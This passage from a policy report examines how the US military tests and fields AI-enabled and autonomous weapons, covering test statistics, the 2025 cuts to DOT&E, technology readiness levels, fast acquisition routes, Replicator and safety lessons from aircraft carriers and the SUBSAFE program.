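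Those reasons are weaker for machine learning, because no programmer wrote the rules the software follows. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that an AI model's behavior often depends heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Testers therefore need more trials and have to rely more on the results.

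### Trials that resemble the battlefield

The formula also applies only if the trials resemble the uses that follow. Three thousand video frames from one afternoon over one desert are closer to a single trial than to 3,000, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. A program tested only on intact tanks in good light may have an excellent record and still fail in a snowy town full of burned-out vehicles and tractors.

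The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions in a report on testing military AI that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and it recommends revising the measures repeatedly as testing goes on (CNAS 2025). An image classifier could label nearly every picture correctly and still slow a crew down if its rare mistakes come when the crew is busiest.

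Test results are even less reliable against an enemy, because an enemy does not choose situations at random. Suppose software mistakes a decoy for a tank only when the decoy has one particular pattern painted on it, and that pattern turned up in 1 of 10,000 realistic trials. An enemy that discovers the pattern will paint it on every decoy at the front. The measured failure rate was correct for the test conditions, but it gives almost no protection against someone looking for failures.

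Militaries struggled to make tests realistic long before AI, as in the early trials of the Navy's Aegis air-defense system. DOT&E still lists unrealistic test-range conditions among the shortcomings it found in fiscal 2025. It wants the Pentagon to build a credible simulated range for autonomous systems, where developers could run the real software and hardware under battlefield-like conditions. This would allow many more trials, though they would be only as realistic as the simulation.

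### A model that changes every month

Updates cause a different difficulty. Suppose a command uses an AI model that its supplier replaces every 30 days, and that testers run 100 independent, realistic trials a day without a failure. (The Pentagon has a 30-day target for new models, so the interval is not far-fetched.)

After one day the testers can rule out failure rates above about 3 percent, and after ten days they can rule out rates above 0.3 percent. On day 30 they can rule out rates above 0.1 percent, but the supplier then retires the model and the count starts again. Ruling out rates above 0.01 percent would take 300 days, by which time the command would be on its tenth model. If troops use each model from the day it arrives, they rely on incomplete test evidence all month. On day 15, for example, the testers can rule out only failure rates above 0.2 percent.

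The command could instead test each model for 30 days before issuing it. Its troops would always be one version behind, but each version would arrive with 3,000 clean trials. For many uses, that delay seems a minor drawback. But under a 30-day fielding deadline, testing would take up all the available time and leave none to fix any problems it found.

Testers can also run more trials. Software can replay recorded cases automatically, and 3,000 replays in a day would be enough to support the 1-in-1,000 claim. This is an advantage of AI over missiles, and the Pentagon manual tells testers to automate as much as they can. Automated replay works best for narrow questions, such as whether the model recognizes a vehicle in an image. It cannot show how a tired staff officer will react to a wrong answer. That requires trials with officers, which are slow.

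Testers might also reuse some evidence from the old model. That is reasonable if the supplier has only changed the screen layout, but much riskier if it has retrained the model, because the new version can match the old one's average accuracy while failing on different cases. According to the manual, repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Running both versions on the same difficult cases will reveal new failures only among those cases.

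The example assumes that nobody would catch any of the failures. With a decision-support system, an officer may reject many of the bad recommendations, so a higher failure rate could be tolerable. But then testers need to measure how well the officer and the software perform together.

### The Pentagon's guidance on testing AI

The Pentagon has written guidance on most of these problems. Its manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks describe how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center on cybersecurity and software. *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect in December 2024 together with *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general policy on operational testing. The manual applies to AI-enabled systems however a service buys them.

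Its most useful requirement is probably that testers keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see, though the two groups may share other data. Keeping this set from developers prevents a contractor from tuning a model, deliberately or not, to the data used to test it. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of examples.

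The manual also requires testers to attack the system, for instance by tampering with the data it learns from or by feeding it inputs designed to deceive it. They must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. The program manager must define in advance which updates will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must also make it possible to notice quickly when data from the field no longer resemble the data they tested with.

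The manual sets no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate, and tells test organizations to define what counts as adequate themselves. A single figure could hardly suit both a radar jammer and a weapon that kills people. But the managers of a program that is behind schedule will have an interest in a low standard, and testers cannot cite a figure from the manual to oppose it.

The largest gap is that the manual expressly excludes generative AI, which includes the language models that military staffs now use, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". The Pentagon's testing office promised to extend the manual when test procedures for the excluded kinds of AI matured, which means that in late 2024 it did not think it had mature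 methods for the kind of AI that has since spread fastest. General testing rules still cover these systems.

Two guidebooks cover the earlier, developmental stage of testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February. The Department of Defense (2025) completed the other, on autonomous systems, in September, and it includes a section on Directive 3000.09.

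The guidance is good, but the annual report that DOT&E published in March 2026 offers little evidence of whether anyone has followed it. The report has no program entries for the Maven Smart System dashboard or the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the two AI programs the public is most likely to have heard of. It does cover uncrewed aircraft, including the Navy's MQ-25 and an Army program for drones launched from other aircraft. The report is organized by weapon, so the evaluation of a larger system could cover an AI component, and other evaluations may be classified.

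DOT&E completed a report for a Senate committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. The office also wrote that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics. It said it planned to study which skills the testing workforce had lost in recent staff cuts.

### The 2025 cuts to DOT&E

Those cuts began at DOT&E itself on May 27, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. The order reduced its authorized civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, and ended contractor support within seven days. Most of that support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that helped evaluate weapons and stored much of the test data.

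Hegseth argued in a memo that the office had functions "affecting our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He projected savings of $300 million a year, around four-fifths of the office's budget, which CBS News put at about $377 million. Civilian salaries can account for only a small part of the $300 million, and most of it presumably came from contracts.

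The argument about speed is more serious than the one about money. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, 2026). Troops who wait two extra years for a defense against drones may die for lack of it, and a testing office that counts only the faults in new weapons will miss that risk. The services' own test agencies also still run the trials, so some of DOT&E's work may have duplicated theirs. But those agencies answer to the services that want the weapons, which is part of the reason Congress created DOT&E.

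Congress asked GAO to examine the results. GAO auditors worked from January to June and published *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO-26-108859) on June 30, 2026. They compared staffing data from before and after the order, interviewed officials at DOT&E and elsewhere in the Pentagon, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The audit covered the office and its workload, and did not look for missed faults in particular weapons.

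GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. DOT&E gained a technical director and a new section for space and strategic warfare. It also regained some posts, reaching 45 by January 2026, but unevenly. According to GAO's table, cyber testing posts fell from 10 to 5, then rose to 9, while land warfare posts fell from 19 to 4 and rose only to 5. Military Times reports that DOT&E had closed a directorate whose responsibilities included emerging technologies, which may matter for AI.

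The losses from the cuts were larger than the gains. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well, and that expertise in electronic warfare was a particular gap. Stopping contractor work disrupted access to test data for about two months. A shortage of secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified programs. GAO concluded that the cuts limit how deeply and how widely DOT&E can oversee testing.

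The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Only some programs left the list because DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Others had finished testing, ended or merged with other programs. Even with the shorter list, programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

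DOT&E's coverage is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast buying route. As of February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programs in that tier, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight there. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. Without a count from before the reorganization, it is unclear how much of the gap the cuts caused. Military Times notes that the route falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to add it.

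Much of GAO's evidence about the effects of the cuts comes from DOT&E staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in their office's survival. Military Times rightly points out that the audit found a risk but no confirmed case of troops receiving a weapon with an undetected fault. The absence of such cases is weak reassurance, though, because the cuts are recent and a smaller testing office is less likely to find faults.

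Testing has also become harder for outsiders to check. In July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, a step the Pentagon described as strengthening operational security. POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal laws on publishing reports to Congress. It found that the files themselves were still on the site in mid-August, and has posted its own copies. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Congress had separately told DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its testing work, but by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

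## Overstated readiness and hurried fielding in weapons buying

Operational testers usually see a weapon only after officials have committed a great deal of money to it. Years earlier, someone has to judge whether its technology is ready to build into a weapon. If that judgment is too hopeful, managers discover problems late and must either miss their deadlines or cut the time for testing. Missing a deadline wastes money and leaves troops with old equipment, but cutting tests threatens safety more directly.

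### The nine readiness levels

The Pentagon expresses this judgment as a technology readiness level, a score from 1 to 9. According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a NASA researcher devised the first such scale in 1974, with seven levels. The table below paraphrases the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) and applies them to an imaginary drone that recognizes tanks.

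| Level | What the developer has shown | The tank-recognizing drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Researchers publish mathematics for recognizing shapes |
| 2 | A possible application | A paper proposes using it on a drone |
| 3 | Key functions work in the laboratory | Code picks out tanks in sample photographs |
| 4 | Basic parts work together in the laboratory | Camera and software run together on a bench |
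| 5 | Parts work in a relevant environment | The software handles realistic images on the drone's type of processor |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A near-final prototype passes demanding simulated missions |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | The prototype finds tanks during a field exercise |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The final drone meets its specifications |
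| 9 | The finished system succeeds in missions | Troops use it successfully in operational tests or in war |

A "relevant environment" imitates the most important and most stressful parts of real use. According to the guidebook, a few demonstrations under favorable conditions are not enough. Developers can either test across the full range of intended uses, or test the important ones and rely on accepted analysis for the rest. The second option is much weaker for machine learning because its behavior between tested conditions is harder to predict.

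A high score also does not mean that a weapon is safe. The Department of Defense notes that the levels do not measure whether a design is valid. A drone at level 7 has found tanks in the field, but it might still mistake one tractor in fifty for a tank.

### Who assigns the score, and when it counts

A program first lists its critical technologies, which are the new technologies, or existing ones used in a new way, that the weapon needs to meet its requirements. Each technology on the list gets its own score, but any that the program leaves off isn't scored.

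The Pentagon's guidance on who should score a technology's readiness has changed. An earlier Department of Defense deskbook gave the job to an independent team of experts. Other guidance, which PPI SE Goldmine's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance* summarizes, has the program manager conduct the assessment with an independent team's help. GAO recommends that an independent team assign the scores, although the program manager or the technology's developer still drafts the plan and supplies much of the evidence. So the office with the most to lose from a low score has a large influence on it, though usually not sole control.

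The scores matter most at two decision points. At Milestone B, when a major program enters full engineering development and the Pentagon commits large sums to it, the traditional standard is level 6. At Milestone C, when production starts, the level expected in the guidebook is 7. GAO prefers level 7 before product development begins, because a design that depends on unproven parts is likely to change.

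Congress loosened the Milestone B rule in December 2024. The responsible official previously had to certify, based on an independent review, that the technology had worked in a relevant environment. The official could waive this requirement to meet critical national security objectives, but budget documents then had to disclose that the program had not satisfied it. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, only requires the official to confirm having considered a list of factors, one of which is that the technology has been demonstrated. On a plain reading, an official could conclude that the technology is not ready and approve the program anyway.

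Congress removed the waiver at the same time because little remained to waive. Committees get a written record of each decision within 15 days and can ask for the reasoning. But outsiders can no longer gauge caution by counting waivers, and a lack of waivers at this stage will not mean that programs are meeting the old standard.

### How optimism enters

GAO describes optimism as pervasive in acquisition. Program managers may accept immature technology because its promised performance wins them funding and support. Contractors have a similar incentive to overrate their technology before the Pentagon awards a contract. Readiness can be overstated without anyone lying, because somebody has to decide whether a trial in good weather was demanding enough to count as "relevant", and most of the people involved want the program to continue.

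More testing can expose an inflated readiness score. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department committed to developing and producing a new weather satellite when only 1 of its 14 critical technologies was mature. When the contractor ran more verification tests, one technology turned out to be less mature than its score indicated. Experts also told GAO that a score remains valid for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. If a supplier replaces an AI model every 30 days, the score might describe a version that troops no longer use.

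Managers can also overstate a program's readiness by assessing each technology separately. Suppose a weapon depends on ten new technologies, and each has a 90 percent chance of maturing on schedule. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten arrive on time is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The program will probably be late, even though each technology is likely to be on time.

The Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned family of 14 weapon systems joined by a network, had 44 critical technologies. At the same assumed odds, the chance of all 44 arriving on time would be about 1 percent. This is only an illustration, because the technologies shared managers and a budget, so their real chances were not independent. Halfway through the program's schedule, after five years and $12 billion, 42 of the 44 were still immature. The Army eventually canceled the program. GAO also blames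 the acquisition strategy, the cost and weak oversight.

Even mature parts may not work well together. The Pentagon has separate scales for how well parts fit together and how ready the whole system is, but the familiar readiness score applies to only one technology. Operators can also be a weak point. Under the guidebook, software can be rated level 6 when analysis of how people will use it has only begun. A weapon with good components can still mislead its crew, as the Patriot's faulty interface did in 2003.

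### What immature technology costs

In 1999, GAO compared products that began development with technologies at different levels. Its later guide reproduces these results:

| Product | Readiness at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
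| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The four cases fit the expected pattern, but they are few, and GAO notes that changes to the Comanche's scope and funding also raised its costs. Both troubled products were military and both successful ones were commercial, so the comparison can't separate the effect of technology readiness from other differences between military and commercial development. For example, the commercial firms may have had easier products to build. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons of military and civilian adopters, and in it the civilian ones were more careful about the technology they started with.

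The F-35 fighter program took a different shortcut by overlapping production with testing. In 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the aircraft. An early development aircraft flew in December 2006, but the first one built to the redesigned, lighter production standard did not fly until June 2008. By then the Pentagon had ordered the first production batches.

The argument for building aircraft before testing ends is that waiting for every test wastes years and leaves a factory idle. But the later testers find a fault, the more aircraft need repairs. If a factory finishes three aircraft a month, a fault found in the first month affects 3 aircraft, and one found after two years affects 72. Pilots may have to fly those aircraft under restrictions until they are repaired.

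In November 2010, engineers found cracks in a bulkhead of the F-35B, the version that lands vertically, about 1,500 hours into a planned 16,000 hours of simulated flying on a ground-test airframe. The Pentagon had already ordered dozens of production F-35s, so the repair involved changing existing aircraft as well as the design. Between 2001 and 2012, the estimated cost of the whole program rose from $233 billion to $396 billion, while the planned number of aircraft fell from 2,866 to 2,457. The cost per aircraft about doubled, before adjusting for inflation, and the overlap between testing and production was one of several causes.

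A major weapon must finish initial operational testing before it goes beyond low-rate production, but the F-35 also shows that this rule can fail to keep early production small. The program finished those tests in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, as the rule required. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered roughly 1,000 aircraft under the heading of low-rate production.

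### Slow programs that still start too early

The problem persists. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, which are expected to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. Of the 72 major programs with cost data, 46 reported increases totaling $122 billion, while 16 reported decreases totaling $47 billion. Major programs now take an average of just over 12 years from their start to deliver a first usable capability. That average leaves out six programs that have not set new dates, so the true figure is probably higher.

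Immature technology only partly explains the delays and higher costs. Program officials also blamed software faults and poor test results, and buying more units raises a program's cost even if all the technology works. But some of the delay comes from programs that started before their technology was ready, so the 12 years should not be taken as a sign of caution.

A less prominent finding is more worrying for safety. Eight programs postponed intermediate steps, such as operational testing or the full-rate production decision, without officially pushing back the date of first use by a similar amount. GAO expects many of those dates to slip eventually. If they don't, the programs will have less time to test and fix the weapons.

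Officials do sometimes cancel or shrink a weapons program. The Army canceled the M-10 Booker, a light armored vehicle, after more than seven years, and the Navy cut its new frigate from 20 ships to 2. But GAO attributes these decisions to long delays and development problems that the programs could not overcome, not to officials judging early on that the weapons were unsafe.

### The middle tier of acquisition

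Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in the fiscal 2016 defense law to give the services a faster route. The services can use it to build prototypes or to field nearly finished systems, with the goal of finishing within five years. Planned spending on the 23 largest current programs on this route totals at least $49 billion.

The route suits technology that already works. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an old aircraft, entered it with critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. Before proposing this route for a new radar jammer, the Navy had two contractors demonstrate prototypes and sent an independent team to assess them.

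Other programs did not check as carefully. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with several technologies at level 6 or below, including some at level 3 or 4. Eleven programs began without identifying their critical technologies. The Army identified those of its XM30 combat vehicle only this year, which GAO says was seven years after the program joined the route, and several turned out to be immature. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber now expects to deliver a first capability 14 years after starting on the "rapid" route.

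The rules allow this. Pentagon policy reserves the middle-tier route for technology mature enough to prototype or field within five years, but sets no minimum readiness level. The law exempts middle-tier programs from major-program status, whatever their cost, so the Milestone B rule does not apply while they remain on this route. They also get less independent test oversight than major programs. GAO recommended requiring programs to start with mature technologies or to develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, and its November 2025 acquisition strategy calls for technology maturation plans as a check on middle-tier programs. It is too early to know whether the recommendation or the strategy will change which programs are admitted.

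### Replicator and its successor

Armed forces may not adopt cheap, autonomous weapons the way they adopt expensive ones. The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 to find a different way of buying. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the program aimed to field thousands of inexpensive, expendable autonomous vehicles within about two years to keep pace with China. Officials expected it to force decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to use. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was then in the formal review that Directive 3000.09 requires.

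By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had received hundreds of vehicles instead of thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in the numbers planned. The Pentagon moved the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

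Trials of related systems exposed safety problems. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California and another ran into it and over its deck. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both incidents to software failures and human error. The Wall Street Journal later described a May 2025 exercise in which more than a dozen drone boats stopped responding and sat idle. Anduril, whose software was involved, responded that it improves its products by failing often in tests.

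Anduril has a point, because trials are meant to find faults. A drone boat's failure in an exercise is evidence that the technology is immature, but not that the Navy tested it carelessly. It would be careless to send the same boat to sea without repairing the fault, or to put people close to it before anyone knew how it behaved. The towing accident looks a little like the second case.

The shortfall in numbers is also ambiguous. Replicator would be a modest example of caution under pressure if officials held back vehicles because they did not work well enough, but a shortfall caused only by slow production would be little evidence either way. The reporting suggests that both factors contributed.

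### The 2026 orders on counter-drone weapons

Hegseth's recent orders on weapons that shoot down or jam drones address the approval process. The first, dated September 28, responded to unauthorized drones over American bases and other sensitive sites. It told the officials who review safety, radio frequencies and software to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). It also called for a single process that would cut the time for software security approvals from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing.

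Parts of this could speed up approval with little loss of rigor. A joint task force is to keep a shared library of technical data, hazard assessments and safety measures. If one base has already studied a jammer's hazards, a second base can start from that study, though it would still need to consider what differs at its own site, such as a nearby airport.

The November 5 corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

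A safety reviewer who approves a bad weapon may be blamed for an accident, while nobody blames a reviewer whose caution left a base undefended. The recording rule reasonably corrects for that by making the consequences of delay visible. But Vincent's two accounts don't mention a matching record for approvals that turn out badly. If there is none, a reviewer with doubts will have to explain a refusal to a task force whose job is speed, but will have to explain an approval only if something goes wrong. The orders don't abolish the reviews, and there is no public evidence yet that reviewers have approved anything they would otherwise have refused.

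### When early fielding is a way to learn

Supporters of faster buying have a good reply to much of this section. They argue that nobody can learn everything about a drone on a test range. Troops will find faults and uses that the engineers didn't foresee, and if the drone is cheap, the maker can fix the next batch within weeks. Waiting for perfect test results, in their view, slows this learning.

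GAO agrees with a good deal of this. *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has wasted billions since 1990 on programs that often failed to deliver anything usable. GAO notes that leading commercial companies deliver a basic version first, then improve it in repeated cycles and invest more as it proves successful. But they also leave immature technology out of that first version and test prototypes with users under real conditions before they finalize the design. Their example supports fielding a simple drone early, but not a complicated one whose software has only worked in a laboratory.

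Early fielding can also supply the thousands of realistic trials that testers need to rule out rare failures. This works only if somebody would notice and record a failure. A unit that loses a drone and launches another without investigating learns almost nothing about why it lost the first. The software must also stay the same throughout the trials.

The argument is strongest for weapons whose failures are cheap, obvious and easy to contain. If a small unarmed scout drone crashes in an empty field, the crash costs some money and its maker learns something. The same is broadly true of a decoy, or of a cargo robot that soldiers can keep their distance from. The argument can also apply to an attack drone if an operator confirms each target and troops use it far from civilians, although the drone could still injure or kill those troops if it turned back toward them.

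Inexpensive weapons can still endanger civilians when they fail, however. A low-cost counter-drone jammer may interfere with an airliner's navigation, and an interceptor that misses its target over a city could fall on people or buildings. Hegseth's orders cover bases and critical infrastructure inside the United States, where such accidents would be most likely to hurt civilians. The services could learn quickly there by starting at remote sites and moving closer to towns as evidence accumulates.

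Learning by fielding works badly for large, expensive systems, because a fault in an F-35 or a submarine takes years to correct and affects every copy already built. It also works badly for nuclear command systems, where a single failure could be catastrophic and there are too few real uses to learn from. It may miss errors in targeting software too, even though the software is cheap to update and troops use it constantly. If the software recommends the wrong building and an officer approves the strike, the developers may never find out that the recommendation was wrong. Early fielding may therefore teach them very little about how often the software is wrong, even though it would teach them a great deal about whether officers like it.

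## Whether military organizations can be highly reliable

Once a weapon reaches the troops, its safety depends largely on the people who operate it. Those who argue that militaries are cautious can point to units that have handled dangerous machinery for decades with very few serious accidents, and such units might handle AI just as well. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether any organization can reliably avoid such accidents, and much of their evidence comes from the US armed forces.

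### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators. Engineers add alarms and backups that stop most single failures, but occasionally several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, there were four failures. The plant could easily have handled any one of them alone, and three had happened before. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

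Perrow argues that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators can't fully see or predict. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can reverse a bad decision next month, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow argues that nuclear weapons and military early warning systems have both properties. He calls their accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even though they may be very rare.

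These two properties also require opposite kinds of control in a chain of command. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only people at the top see the whole system. Complexity requires local control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of faults. Perrow doubts that an organization can have both at once.

Military AI could cause a normal accident even if each program involved had passed its own tests. For example, one program misidentifies a returning friendly drone as an enemy one, a second automatically launches an interceptor, and a third, run by a neighboring unit, classifies the interceptor as an attack. *Machine Failing* quotes an expert on AI governance who expects such problems to be "particularly acute" in military uses.

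The theory is less useful for predicting which systems will have accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and that airliners crash very rarely, although Perrow classed both as complex and tightly coupled. Perrow himself conceded that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues also object that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and required aircraft to stay far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. In the drone example, a required pause before the interceptor launches would loosen the coupling, but it would also give a real attacker more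 time.

### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's prediction: an electric utility, air traffic control and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw on the carriers. They followed two ships, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, through training and deployment under a total of four captains, and Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third carrier.

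An aircraft carrier is an unlikely place to find high reliability, because almost the whole crew turns over about every forty months and many of the people handling live bombs and running engines are about 20 years old. The researchers found flight operations much less formal than the rigid hierarchy, with formal orders and salutes, that they had expected. Officers from different units argued out the next day's flight plan and appealed to a superior only when they were stuck.

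Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. The sailor doesn't ask permission first, because an approaching aircraft could land before the request got up the chain of command. The pilot flies past and tries again. Superiors may review the decision later, but they don't punish the sailor if it was wrong, and they often offer public congratulations if it was right.

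The crew also checks everything several times. For each landing, sailors must set four engines that control the cables used to catch the aircraft. Setting them for too heavy an aircraft can tear off the aircraft's tailhook, and setting them for too light an aircraft can let it roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen as the settings are read out, ready to react to anything unusual. By April 1987, aircraft had landed this way on the *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft.

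That is an impressive record by the standards of weapons testing. If we treat each landing as an independent trial, 250,000 landings without a loss put the 95 percent upper bound on the loss rate from this cause at about 1 in 83,000. But the Navy did not record wrong settings that somebody caught in time, so the figures don't show how often the crew came close to a loss.

The researchers credit constant training for much of this. Nearly everyone aboard is teaching one job while learning another, and long-serving chief petty officers carry knowledge from ship to ship. New arrivals question old habits, which makes complacency less likely.

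Carrier crews were also cautious about new technology, changing a proven method only after some unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement in the field. Operators of sophisticated radars still logged data with grease pencils. The *Carl Vinson* did try an ambitious computer system called ZOG. To work as intended, it would have needed almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran, but probably no one in the Navy had that knowledge, and much of it had never been written down. Developers of AI for military staffs are likely to face the same difficulty.

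### What the carrier studies can't show

The Berkeley group picked organizations because they had good records. Leveson and colleagues object that this selection can't show which practices produced the records, because carriers with many accidents might also have had constant chatter and perpetual training. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same field, describes a gun drill with a step nobody could explain until a World War I veteran recognized it as holding the horses. Reliable organizations probably keep some useless steps too, and an observer can't easily tell which. The book also notes that the teams studied subunits, such as the flight deck, that don't necessarily represent the ship or the Navy.

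The researchers watched carriers in peacetime, which is a more serious limit for judging weapons. If the weather turned bad, the captain could delay or cancel flying without major consequences. In war, an admiral may need the aircraft in the air even in bad weather. Leveson and colleagues argue that the peacetime slack made the carriers loosely coupled, in which case their record does not test Perrow's theory. Rochlin and colleagues themselves acknowledged that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime.

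They also found signs of strain in peacetime. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher. They called the Navy a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit it isn't ready "until the situation is far into the red zone".

The sailor's decision to stop a landing is also unusually easy. Leveson and colleagues point out that junior sailors can change the plan only by moving to a state that is almost always safe. Sending an aircraft around again rarely endangers anyone because there is little other traffic around the ship. At a busy airport, the same maneuver has brought airliners too close to others taking off on a crossing runway.

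Whether an operator can safely halt an AI-enabled weapon depends on what the weapon is doing. Stopping a planned strike on a warehouse usually does little harm because the warehouse can be struck later, so the flight-deck rule could transfer quite well. But an operator who stops a ship's defensive gun may let a missile through. The operator also has to notice that something is wrong. A sailor can see a vehicle on the runway, but a school mislabeled as a barracks in a database may look like any other target on a screen.

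### SUBSAFE

The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, works very differently from a flight deck. It began after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy thinks one or more of about 3,000 brazed pipe joints failed and let water into the engine room (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). In the Navy's account, the water shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

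The Navy had some warning. During the *Thresher*'s last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of the joints with a new ultrasonic method, provided the work did not delay the ship. They found that 14 percent were substandard, a rate that would mean more than 400 substandard joints across the whole submarine.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. The program has a narrow purpose, which is to make sure that a submarine keeps water out and can get back to the surface if it floods. Within that boundary, the rules are strict:

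- Workers must produce a signed record of each job, such as a weld inspection or a pressure test. Without this "objective quality evidence" the Navy won't certify the submarine, however good the work was.
- Anyone who later opens up a certified system has to document the work and restore the system to its certified condition.
- Auditors check individual submarines, and also the shipyards, contractors and headquarters offices that work on them.
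- Three separate offices take part in certification. One manages the submarine's cost and schedule, one sets the technical standards, and one runs the safety program. Any of them can stop the process until somebody resolves its concern.

Engineers can still approve exceptions, but the decision is made by a technical specialist who is personally accountable for it, rather than by the manager who has to meet the deadline. All personnel also take annual training that includes listening to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

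From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has since lost the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine was lost in the program's first 50 years. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 17 in that time. Better designs and materials probably explain part of the improvement, since many of the earlier losses involved much cruder boats. But the gap is so large, and the rules address the *Thresher*'s faults so directly, that SUBSAFE very likely saved lives. Researchers writing for the U.S. Naval Institute studied records that the Navy began releasing in 2020 after a lawsuit, and concluded that the program could have prevented the *Thresher*'s loss.

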